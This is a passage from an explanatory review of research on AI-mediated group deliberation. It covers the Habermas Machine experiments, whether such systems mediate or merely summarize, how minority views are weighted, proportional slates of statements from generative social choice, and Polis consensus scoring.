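People may also agree with a statement because it is vague enough for each of them to read it differently. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, looked for this effect in two large public discussions. They had language models play people with different interests and judge whether each proposal permitted or prohibited specific cases. A proposal's ambiguity score was 0 if the judges agreed about every case and 1 if they were evenly split on every case. More ambiguous proposals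 did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

Vagueness is also an unlikely explanation for the rise in group agreement, because people rated the same fixed position before and after. The machine could make its own statements vague, but it could not reword a position such as "Taxes are too high". Vagueness may still be one reason why people, including some who had not changed their position, endorsed particular group statements.

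### The virtual citizens' assembly

Participants in these experiments came from an online recruitment platform, where people over 65 were underrepresented. For a broader sample, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits people for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023.

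All the groups discussed the same nine questions, three per session. The subjects were immigration, the retirement age, the prison population, Brexit, climate change, universal childcare, the minimum wage, national pride and the value of the internet. The procedure was the same as in the main cohorts. People endorsed the group statements about as strongly as in those cohorts, and group agreement rose again.

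Because every group had the same questions, the team could also check whether groups that never met moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
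| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was too uncertain to count as a shift. Tessler said at a 2025 event, described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), that the shifts in opinion were small and views on entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

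The evidence is strong for the shifts on prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Those three passed the usual significance test, which gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no real effect. With nine questions, we should expect about one false positive in every two assemblies. This part of the analysis was also exploratory, so it is best to treat all five shifts as findings to check in another assembly.

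If separate groups shift their views in the same direction, the machine may have pushed them. Tessler and colleagues therefore tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the machine's statements leaned towards it. They found no statistically reliable link, but the estimate pointed in that direction and the sample was small, so a modest push remains possible. They did not run a parallel assembly without the machine, which would have shown whether people shift the same way after an hour of thinking and writing about these subjects.

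The exercise also left out much of what a citizens' assembly normally does. It had no fact-finding phase or expert testimony, so participants rated the positions on prisons and the minimum wage without first hearing from a criminologist or an economist. A round took about 15 minutes, which is hardly enough time to study a policy.

### What the experiments did not measure

Participants gave their final ratings in the same session as the discussions, and the paper reports no later survey, so it doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted. This would have been easy to check in the assembly, where the same people came back for two more weeks and could have rated the first week's positions again.

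The team did not measure later behaviour either. Nobody had to vote, donate, sign anything or give anything up, and no public body had promised to act on the statements. Only the human mediators had a financial stake in the text. The results therefore provide little evidence on the fourth question from the 2020 agenda's two games, whether an agreement affects what people later do. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* raises the question of whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

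In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, points to a different omission. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more, or felt more empathy for people they disagreed with. He asks whether the machine finds only "a linguistic compromise" and leaves the underlying tensions unresolved. This matters for cooperation because people who have agreed on a policy often have to rely on each other to carry it out.

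Sætra also asks whether people came away understanding opposing views better, and there is some evidence on this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that participants often said in surveys that they had learned about other viewpoints and about the issue. They usually felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Because these are self-reports, a stronger test would ask participants to explain an opponent's position and have the opponent judge the explanation.

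### Replications and later trials

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication by December 2026. Tessler and colleagues did repeat their own result across the three main cohorts and the assembly, including on topics they had kept out of the training data. But all this evidence comes from one country, one team and a very old model. A current model would probably write better statements than Chinchilla did and beat the same mediators by a wider margin. It might not bring groups any closer together than Chinchilla did, though, if the convergence comes mainly from the procedure.

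*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes one of the closest follow-ups, a randomized experiment in Finland in spring 2026. About 400 university students deliberated about the use of AI in higher education. The experiment independently varied whether AI was used to help them learn about the subject and whether it was used to integrate their viewpoints. It can therefore separate the effects of these two uses, which the British experiments could not do because the Habermas Machine only integrates viewpoints. The team measured knowledge and trust as well as attitudes, but their conference abstract reports no results.

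*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested newer models as facilitators in live conversations among groups of three people working on a charity allocation task. Average satisfaction was 4.5, apparently out of 5, whether groups had no AI, a facilitator that summarized the discussion, or one that used another strategy. People felt about equally heard in all three conditions. Scores this high left little room for improvement, so the trial does not show that facilitation is useless.

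The same paper also compared three models. Participants rated Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution to productivity at 3.1, compared with 4.2 for GPT-5 mini and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their satisfaction was almost the same with all three. People can evidently enjoy a discussion whether or not they think the AI helped, which is a good reason to measure what groups decide as well as how they feel.

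Talking to a capable model may not be enough to bring people's political views closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured Americans' views before and after one-to-one conversations with six language models, covering 65 policy questions. It compared the changes with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of people receives balanced information and discusses an issue in small groups. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no evidence that the conversations with language models did. The polls differed from the chats in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered. It could be contact with other people's views, which the Habermas Machine provides indirectly. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) combined the two approaches by having Americans talk to a chatbot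 before they met in groups.

Simulated participants would make replication much cheaper, but they seem to agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave AI agents the beliefs that real people had brought to a group puzzle and had the agents discuss it. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had. Part of the gap arose because some people had stayed silent, but a substantial difference remained in groups where everyone took part. The experiment used a single puzzle with a correct answer, so the size of the error may differ for political questions. A simulated trial of the Habermas Machine would still be hard to trust, because the rate of agreement is the most important outcome for it to reproduce accurately.

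## Which results a good summary alone could explain

Good summarizing alone could explain why people prefer the Habermas Machine's statements, and perhaps the convergence too. A pure summarizer would restate people's opinions accurately and clearly without predicting their reactions. Bakker and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2022 between consensus statements, which have to win over the people whose opinions went into them, and opinion summaries, which researchers usually ask outsiders to judge.

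It can be hard to tell from a finished text whether a system has mediated between people or only summarized their views. In one example from the 2022 system, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The system's statement kept the current limits, asked for stricter enforcement in places such as school areas, and said people needed more education about how speed affects fuel efficiency and pollution. A plain summary would have reported that one person wanted lower limits. This statement dropped that demand and turned some of the reasons behind it into a call for education, which none of the three had proposed. That could be a compromise or a loose summary.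 Experiments can make this easier to tell if a pure summarizer and a mediator would produce different results.

### Longer and clearer statements

A pure summarizer could have beaten the human mediators just by writing more. The machine's statements averaged 125.9 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had run several pilot tests to find ways to get the mediators to write more. Participants favored longer statements in their rankings and in their ratings of agreement and quality. After controlling for length, Tessler and colleagues found that participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. They report this only for the agreement ratings, so length may account for some of the 56% preference.

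A group of 155 outside raters also judged the statements on nine qualities, which is a better measure of good writing than length. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical than the mediators', better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarizing. The article's one-page overview nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, perhaps because of the item about the writer's own opinion.

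The machine had no clear lead on fair summary, which is some evidence against the view that it is an exceptionally good summarizer. The ratings fit better with the machine summarizing about as fairly as an amateur and writing better prose. But the raters had no stake in the discussions and could not tell whether someone who opposed a policy would accept a particular sentence about it, so a skilled mediator might have received much the same scores.

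### What the critiques added

Participants preferred the revised statements to the first ones by about two to one, but this could have been because they had put effort into writing critiques. People tend to value a result more when they have worked for it, which psychologists call effort justification. Tessler and colleagues tested this with 245 new participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. The participants then ranked the statements written with the critiques and those written without them.

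The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, even after the team allowed for length. Everyone had made the same effort, so effort cannot explain the difference. What people wrote in their critiques improved the statements.

A system that only summarizes would also have passed this test, because the critiques would have given it more to summarize. A critique often says outright what its writer wants changed. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant who agreed with a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. An editor could add that warning to the statement without predicting anyone's reaction. The experiment provides good evidence that feedback helps, but little evidence about whether the machine does more with it than a careful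 editor would.

### Reading other people's views

A summary tells each member of a group what the others think. If this information were enough to bring people together, reading the original opinions should work as well. Tessler and colleagues had 372 people in 75 groups rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement fell by half a point, a change indistinguishable from zero. The difference in convergence between these groups and those that had used the machine was statistically reliable.

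This is evidence against information alone as the cause, but weaker evidence against a summarizer, because a summary differs from a set of separate opinions. It combines them in one text, probably leaves out the angriest phrases, and may give readers the impression that the group has a shared view. Any of these differences could change people's views even if the summarizer doesn't predict what each person would accept.

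The opinion-reading groups also had no critique round, but that probably doesn't explain why they failed to converge. The contest with human mediators had no critique round either, and in the exploratory analysis its groups converged about as much when the human's statement won as when the AI's did. This suggests that convergence depends mainly on having a single text written on behalf of the group, which an amateur can write.

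Researchers could test whether the text has to be a compromise by giving some groups a neutral summary ("three of you favour the tax and two oppose it, for these reasons") and others a statement written to win agreement. None of the seven experiments that Tessler and colleagues list made this comparison, so a good summary alone could still explain the convergence.

### Taking the machine apart

The best evidence against the summary account comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove part of a system to see how much worse it performs. If the machine only summarized, it would not need predicted rankings, so it should perform almost as well without the simulated election that uses them.

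The explainer *habermas machine* describes a session that compared four versions of the machine. Two used a fine-tuned language model to write drafts, and two used the original model. Only one version in each pair held a simulated election among its drafts. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that people strongly endorsed. Good summarizing alone does not easily explain this, since the same model did worse without the election.

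The full machine, which includes the election, did not always win. In the session on compulsory voting, its statement won the first vote, but a statement by the fine-tuned writer without an election won the second.

The 2022 system gave a different pattern. Bakker and colleagues started with a model given only instructions, added one feature at a time, and estimated how much each addition increased people's agreement with the statements.

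| Feature added | Estimated gain in agreement |
|---|---|
| Three worked examples in the instructions | 0.05 (not reliable) |
| Fine-tuning on statements people had rated highly for quality | 0.40 |
| Choosing the best of 16 drafts by predicted agreement | 0.12 |

The units come from a statistical model and are useful only for comparing the rows. Fine-tuning helped about three times as much as choosing between drafts. Because the team had selected the training statements for quality without considering agreement, most of the gain in 2022 probably came from better writing, as we would expect if a good summary alone explained the result. The two systems differed in their training data, reward models and methods of combining preferences, and it is unclear which difference made prediction so much more useful in 2024.

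Running the 2024 election with a different group's opinions, then showing the winning draft to the original group, would test whether the election worked mainly by picking drafts that almost anyone would like. If the original group liked this draft as much as the one chosen using their own opinions, the machine would be selecting generally popular statements. A lower rating would mean that it was tailoring its choice to the group.

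### Plain summaries against selected ones

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, provides a more direct comparison. Users write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o-mini to combine the existing notes on a post into 100 candidate notes. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicted how a random jury of users would rate each candidate. The system then chose the one with the best predicted support across different viewpoints.

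In a follow-up experiment, participants rated the chosen notes as more helpful than ordinary summaries from the same generator 61.5% of the time. If summarizing were all that mattered, the figure should have been close to 50%. In the main experiment, people preferred the chosen notes to the best human-written ones 75.2% of the time. The two percentages come from different questions, but together they suggest that a plain summary was already better than the human notes and that selection improved it further.

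Some of the improvement may not come from predicting people's reactions, because before choosing a note, the system rejected candidates that were too long, speculated, expressed opinions or introduced new links. A fact-check is also easier to agree on than a policy, since someone can find a note about the president's legal powers helpful without giving up anything they want.

Builders of newer systems sometimes instruct the language model to write a consensus statement. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) includes instructions to write one clear, detailed opinion for a group and to "avoid summary-style language or listing multiple viewpoints". These instructions would change the style of almost any model's answer, but they do not ensure that the people in the group would accept the opinion. A text that reads like a consensus is therefore poor evidence that the system found one.

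A text can also resemble people's opinions without being a consensus. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) compared three models as facilitators of controversial discussions in Greek, mainly using cosine similarity, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba were equally effective at leading users to consensus, but their proposals were further from people's original views than ChatGPT's and took more attempts to become acceptable. People can evidently accept a proposal that departs from what they first wrote, so judging the models only by similarity would favour summaries over compromises.

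### Predicting what one person will endorse

Early evidence favoured specialised models for predicting individual responses. The machine's small reward model, for example, beat Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bakker and colleagues had found a similar advantage in writing, where people preferred statements from a fine-tuned system with 1.4 billion parameters to those from a 70-billion-parameter model given only instructions and examples. Both results are now dated, and the Gemini test did not measure whether Gemini could write better statements.

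According to *habermas machine*, the team tried two ways of using Gemini to rank candidate statements for a person. In one, they gave Gemini the person's opinion and all the statements and asked for a ranking. In the other, they ranked the statements by the probability Gemini assigned to their words given the person's opinion. Neither method matched the reward model. The explainer calls the second one "pretty strange", and it does seem to measure what a person might write rather than what that person would accept.

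Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use a similar kind of probability to write statements a word or part of a word at a time. A language model stands in for each member of the group, usually after reading that member's opinion. If member *i*'s model gives the successive words of a statement the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the member's score is

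*U*ᵢ = β(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + …)

where β is a positive scaling factor. The system searches for the statement whose lowest score is as high as possible.

Suppose the next word could be "ban" or "limit". One member's model gives "ban" a probability of 0.6 and the other's gives it 0.01, while both give "limit" 0.2. "Ban" has the higher average, but "limit" is better for the member who likes the choice least, so a search that looked only one word ahead would choose "limit". Blair and Larson report that their method produced statements that fitted the worst-off member better than those of several other systems, including the Habermas Machine. But their measure of fit relies on models that stand in for people, and the Gemini result is a reason to get real people's ratings before concluding that the least satisfied member would be happier.

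*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a larger test of newer models, in which 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion and then rated an AI summary of other people's opinions on the same question. They rated how well it represented their own view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for making policy. The researchers then asked language models to predict the ratings from each person's opinion and the summaries.

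The correlation between the predicted and actual ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The larger models did better than the smallest, which did poorly on every measure. A small model that the researchers fine-tuned on people's ratings averaged about 0.48, while the best model without such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20. Specialised training therefore still helped in 2025, although the two averages come from slightly different versions of the test data.

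This advantage may also come partly from recognising good summaries. Six people had rated each summary, and the researchers split the responses at random into training and test sets, so almost every summary in the test must also have appeared in training with other people's ratings. The small model could have learned which summaries were popular without learning much about who would like them. Even 0.48 leaves most of the variation in people's responses unexplained, and a mediator with such rough predictions would often misjudge a member of a five-person group.

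De and colleagues had more success predicting individual ratings of fact-checks. Their model scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they combined the predictions for a jury, they identified the most helpful note on a post 70% of the time, almost twice as often as chance. But the model used each person's past ratings to estimate their general viewpoint and how readily they called notes helpful. Most mediators lack this information, and one working with people for the first time has only a paragraph or two from each. Some of the model's accuracy must also come from knowing that certain people are generous raters, which doesn't help find a statement that a particular opponent would accept.

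More recent evidence on general models is limited. *GitSearch* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's judgments of 300 fact-checking notes with people's ratings and found a moderately good correlation of 0.449. But the test measured judgments of whether a note was helpful, not how someone with known political views would respond to it. GPT-5.2 is also well behind the best models of December 2026.

Jarrett and colleagues tried to predict people's words as well as their ratings. They trained models to write the critique a particular person would write, given that person's original opinion and the draft group statement. In the wealth-tax example, the critique from their larger fine-tuned model (30 billion parameters) agreed with the draft and warned that a severe tax would make people leave, much like the real participant's critique. The smaller model's critique only praised the draft. The participant had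 introduced the warning with "as I said earlier", so the larger model may only have repeated a point from the original opinion.

Jarrett and colleagues then gave the Habermas Machine imitation critiques in place of a whole group's real ones. When the imitations came from fine-tuned models, the predicted agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all. If real people's ratings confirmed this, it would count against the summary account, because an imitation critique contains no new information from the person. Any improvement it brought would have to come from working out how that person might react. However, they used a reward model to estimate agreement, and they did not report how the machine would have done without critiques.

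Predicting how a whole discussion will end may be harder than predicting one response. The AI agents in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people they imitated, even in groups where everyone took part. A mediator that relied on such simulations would predict agreement far too often.

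Testing a current model on the original task would be cheap, because Tessler and colleagues have published their participants' opinions and rankings. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. A current model may have been trained on these data, so a test with a few hundred new participants would be more convincing.

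## How minority and majority views are weighted

A mediator that predicts everyone's reactions well must still decide how far its statement should lean towards the majority. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities influenced the Habermas Machine's first statements roughly in proportion to their numbers, and had somewhat more influence after the critiques. These measurements assume that people write what they really think, since someone who exaggerates would appear to hold a more extreme position.

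### Placing a statement between two sides

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Tessler and colleagues used a model called Sentence-T5, which turns each text into 768 numbers. For each question they embedded a sentence that agreed ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and one that disagreed, and then drew a line between the two. If *n* is the embedding of the disagreeing sentence and *a* that of the agreeing one, a text with embedding *x* has the position

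position = (*x* − *n*) · (*a* − *n*) / |*a* − *n*|²

On this scale the disagreeing sentence is at 0 and the agreeing one at 1. The team then treated the position of a group statement, *s*, as a mixture of the minority's position, *m*, and the majority's, *M*:

*s* = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *M*

where *w* is the minority's weight.

Suppose three people in a group of five favour a tax rise, with opinions at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.8. The other two oppose it, with opinions at 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. If the group statement is at 0.6, then 0.6 = 0.3*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), where *w* is the minority's weight. This gives *w* = 0.4, which matches the minority's 40% share of the group. If the critiques then move the statement to 0.55, *w* rises to 0.5, and the two opponents together have the same weight as the three supporters.

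An estimate of *w* from one group would be very noisy, so the team estimated it across many groups. Minorities averaged 29% of members. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, with a standard error of 0.03. The critiques therefore moved the typical statement toward the minority by about 7% of the distance between the two sides. According to the team, the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision gives the minority more of what it wants.

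We would also expect a plain summary to weight the minority roughly by its size. In the example, 0.6 is the average of the five opinions, and a writer who gave each person equal space would probably come close to it. The rise after the critiques is also consistent with summarizing, since people in the minority presumably have more complaints. So although the weights are good evidence that the machine did not ignore minorities, they are little evidence that it mediated.

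### What the weight leaves out

The scale captures only part of what people think. The positions of people's written opinions on it had a correlation of 0.64 with their own ratings of the issue, accounting for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. About 96% of group statements fell between the most extreme opinions in the group. A compromise would fall there, but a vague statement probably would too.

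A statement can also mention a view without accommodating it. "Some of us worry about small shops, but we support the tax" and "We support the tax, with an exemption for small shops" could easily have similar positions, though only the exemption gives opponents anything. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes a prompt that explicitly separates mentioning a view from accommodating it. The prompt instructs a language model to count the opinions on each side and respect "the decision of the majority", while using substantive arguments from all valid opinions. The minority can then influence the reasons in the text but not its verdict.

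The opposite error can also occur. A new idea may satisfy the minority without moving the statement along the line, like the suggestion about voter turnout in the session on compulsory voting. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* concedes that this makes the measure imperfect.

An average weight of 0.29 could also come from a weight of zero in one group and 0.58 in the next. To see how well voting rules protect minorities in each case, Chooi and colleagues compared them on 100 simulated voters and 100 statements per topic, using the proportional veto core as their standard. They scored each rule by how much blocking power every coalition would have to lose before none could veto the winning statement. A rule designed for the purpose averaged below 0.001, and the Schulze method scored about ten times worse. A points system, the kind of rule that copies can distort, did better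 than the Schulze method. Counting only first choices did worse than picking a statement at random.

The right weight is unclear. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that a group has no collective will independent of the procedure for finding it, so every method assumes something about what counts as representative. Blair and Larson build in concern for the worst-off member, for instance, and the Habermas Machine's designers could change its voting rule to amplify minorities. Proportional weight is a sensible default, but it seems too little when the minority would lose their homes under a policy and the majority would lose only a few pounds.

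### Why majorities grew

In Tessler and colleagues' main cohorts, about 77% of rounds began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. People's ratings also moved towards the majority's position overall.

These figures probably understate the pull towards the majority. In a group split 4 to 1, four people could join the minority but only one could join the majority. If everyone were equally likely to change sides, minorities would grow more often than majorities. Minorities grew less often, so people in the minority seem to have been considerably more likely to switch, although neutral members complicate the comparison.

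Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not reliably move further towards the majority (an estimate of 0.058, with a standard error of 0.07). Such movement would be expected if people drifted towards whatever they read most, so the team concluded that the contents of the statements mattered, not mere exposure to the majority's view.

I put limited weight on this test because of how it classified statements. A statement counted as leaning towards the majority only if it fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. In a divided group of five, the median opinion usually belongs to someone in the majority. In the tax example the median is 0.7, so the statement at 0.6 would count as leaning towards the minority, even though it is closer to the majority's average.

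Conformity is harder to rule out. People who read one another's opinions without a mediator did not converge, so being outnumbered does not seem to be enough to make people conform. But a statement written for the whole group may put more pressure on a dissenter than four separate opinions do. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the Habermas Machine result "underdetermined" because it cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that was acceptable enough to everyone. It would help to give two sets of groups the same arguments and tell only one set how many members held each view. Any extra change in opinion in that set would come from the headcount. This change would not necessarily be irrational, since someone unsure about a tax's effects has some reason to take notice when most others disagree.

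The model's own political slant could also have moved people. The test for this in the virtual citizens' assembly could not rule out a modest push (the estimate was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07). Because the test compared groups with one another, it would miss a slant that pushed every group equally. It would also miss a statement that took a middle position but gave one side the better arguments.

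Even if Chinchilla were found to be unbiased, that finding would not apply to a mediator built on a current chatbot. Chooi and colleagues cite evidence that base models, which have learned only to predict text, are more politically moderate than the same models after companies train them further. They suggest using a base model, or one fine-tuned for the purpose, to write more neutral drafts.

### Views that drop out of large summaries

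A summary of a thousand opinions can't include everyone's main point the way a statement for five people can. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from most people's. Eighteen language models then summarized the opinions, and the small model trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

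Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored lower with every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. These scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. Randomly chosen sets of opinions differed by 0.002 at most, so the difference in group size alone does not explain the gaps.

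The two methods picked out mostly different people. Many of those who felt alone in their opinion had expressed a fairly common one, often hesitantly, and models may overlook hesitant writing. People with unusual opinions often didn't realize that few others shared them.

These gaps are small but not negligible, because the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07. But the scoring model may undervalue unusual opinions. Some gap is also fair, because a one-page summary should not give one person's use of AI for brewing kombucha as much space as a worry that 300 people share. The study did not measure whether minorities get less than their share, which is the real concern.

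The researchers tested whether summaries also depend on the order of the opinions and found no meaningful effect. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) nevertheless cites this research as evidence that they do.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a reward model may be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. These people could lose influence even if the simulated election counts all votes equally, because it would get their votes wrong. One remedy the paper suggests is to show people the predictions and let them make corrections.

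### Several statements instead of one

In *Generative Social Choice*, first released in 2023, Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues propose expressing a group's views in a slate of several statements rather than one text. The statements may contradict one another, and each represents an equal share of the people. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who broadly agree have a claim to one of the five.

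The method uses two kinds of query to a language model. In a *discriminative query*, the model estimates how well a given statement would represent a given person. In a *generative query*, the model is given a set of people and a number *r*, and tries to write the statement that *r* of them would all rate as highly as possible. If *r* is 1, the model can write one person's ideal statement, but if *r* is the size of the whole set, it has to look for a statement that nobody dislikes too much.

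To build a slate of *k* statements for *n* people, the procedure requests the statement that would best satisfy *n*/*k* people, adds it to the slate, assigns it to the *n*/*k* people who like it most, and sets those people aside. It repeats these steps with the remaining people until the slate is full.

This produces a guarantee called *balanced justified representation*. In plain words, if a group is big enough to deserve a statement and its members could all have been happy with the same one, the slate cannot leave every one of them less happy than that. Formally, write *u*ᵢ(α) for how well statement α represents person *i*. It must be possible to assign each person *i* a statement ω(*i*) from the slate, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group *S*, statement α and level θ meet all of these conditions:

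- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in *S*
- *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ for everyone in *S*

To see why the procedure satisfies this, suppose a group met all three conditions, and consider its first member to receive a statement. The whole group was still waiting at that point, so the model could have offered α, which at least *n*/*k* people rate at θ or more. The statement it chose must have been at least as good for the people who received it, so that member rates it at θ or more, which contradicts the third condition.

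Suppose six people want a slate of three statements about fuel tax, so any two people who agree deserve one of the three. They would rate four possible statements from 0 to 6 as follows.

| | Persons 1 and 2 | Persons 3 and 4 | Persons 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raise the tax and refund the money** | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Raise the tax and spend it on buses** | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **Leave the tax alone** | 1 | 0 | 6 |
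| **Think about it again next year** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The procedure picks the first three statements, and everyone gets a 6. A slate that replaced "Leave the tax alone" with "Think about it again next year" would break the guarantee, because persons 5 and 6 would get a 4 when they could both have had a 6. So the guarantee protects minorities from bland compromises as well as from hostile majorities. But it doesn't protect a minority that is too small. If person 6 changed sides, person 5 would no longer be guaranteed a statement.

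### The abortion trial

Fish and colleagues tried the method in August 2024 with 100 Americans, who wrote at length about abortion. GPT-4o answered the queries but was poor at identifying people who might agree with each other. The researchers therefore grouped similar people with a clustering program and had GPT-4o write statements for the groups. Three of the final five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The last expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

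A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to make the ratings as high as possible. 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five representative statements. With those statements, 78 people gave one of the same top two ratings. Most of the success therefore seems to come from allowing five statements and matching people to the best ones, with a modest gain from the procedure used to generate them.

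The researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have been better off with a single statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five members for the researchers' slate and nine for GPT-4o's. It would take 20 members to break the guarantee, so this check did not show either slate to be unfair.

The trial also provides some of the better evidence that a language model can predict individual reactions. When two people had rated the same statement differently, GPT-4o correctly predicted who liked it more 83% of the time, so it was not just recognising popular statements. But it had much more information about each person than the Habermas Machine does, including answers to a survey that typically took 26 minutes and ratings of four other statements. Opinions on abortion may also be unusually easy to predict.

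### Space in proportion to support

A slate can mislead readers about how common each view is. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length make the group look evenly split. In the 2025 sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia therefore limit the total number of words and divide them in proportion to support, so the nine people would get 90% of the words.

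If the model's predictions of people's ratings can be wrong by up to β points, and everything else works perfectly, the guarantee weakens by 2β points. No procedure can guarantee more. An error of one point on a seven-point scale could therefore leave a group two points worse off, which might be the difference between a statement its members endorse and one they only tolerate. The new method beat four simpler ones on drug reviews and on proposals for improving a town in Kentucky, but GPT-4o supplied the ratings in those tests, so they still need repeating with people.

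A slate is a summary, and it can succeed without anyone compromising. It would represent all six people in the fuel tax example perfectly, but they would still have to decide whether to raise the tax. The slate could help by showing that four of them want to raise it and disagree only about the money, but finding a deal that persons 5 and 6 could accept would be a separate task.

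## Tools that map opinion, prepare participants or deliberate on their behalf

### Mapping opinion with Polis

Polis shows a group its members' opinions and leaves any compromise to them. The platform dates from 2012, and its core method needs no language model. In *Polis* (2021), Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain that an organiser poses a question and usually adds some opening statements. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time. They can submit short statements of their own for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to one another.

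The software records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Suppose seven people vote on three statements about a high street.

| | Close the street to cars | Keep every parking space | Let delivery vans in before 9 am |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1** | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Person 2** | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Person 3** | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Person 4** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Person 5** | 1 | not seen | 0 |
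| **Person 6** | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Person 7** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Polis fills the gap in person 5's row with the average of the other votes on parking, −0.33. A real table may have hundreds of columns, so the software reduces it to a flat map on which people who voted alike are close together. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes vary most. A clustering program then divides the people on the map into two to five groups. Here it might put persons 1 to 5 in one group and persons 6 and 7 in the other.

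The last step is to find statements that every group supports. For each statement, Polis estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees, then multiplies the groups' chances together. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, gives each group's estimate as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) in its explainer *Group Informed Consensus*. The estimate is one half when nobody in the group has voted.

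| | Larger group | Smaller group | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close the street to cars** | 6/7 | 1/4 | 0.21 |
| **Keep every parking space** | 1/6 | 3/4 | 0.13 |
| **Let delivery vans in before 9 am** | 4/7 | 3/4 | 0.43 |

Closing the street and letting the vans in each have the support of five of the seven people, but letting the vans in scores twice as high because its support comes from both groups. Such scores assume that a statement very different people like is a good representative of them all, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the "bridging hypothesis". Unlike a slate, the score gives each group the same weight whatever its size, so two people here count as much as five.

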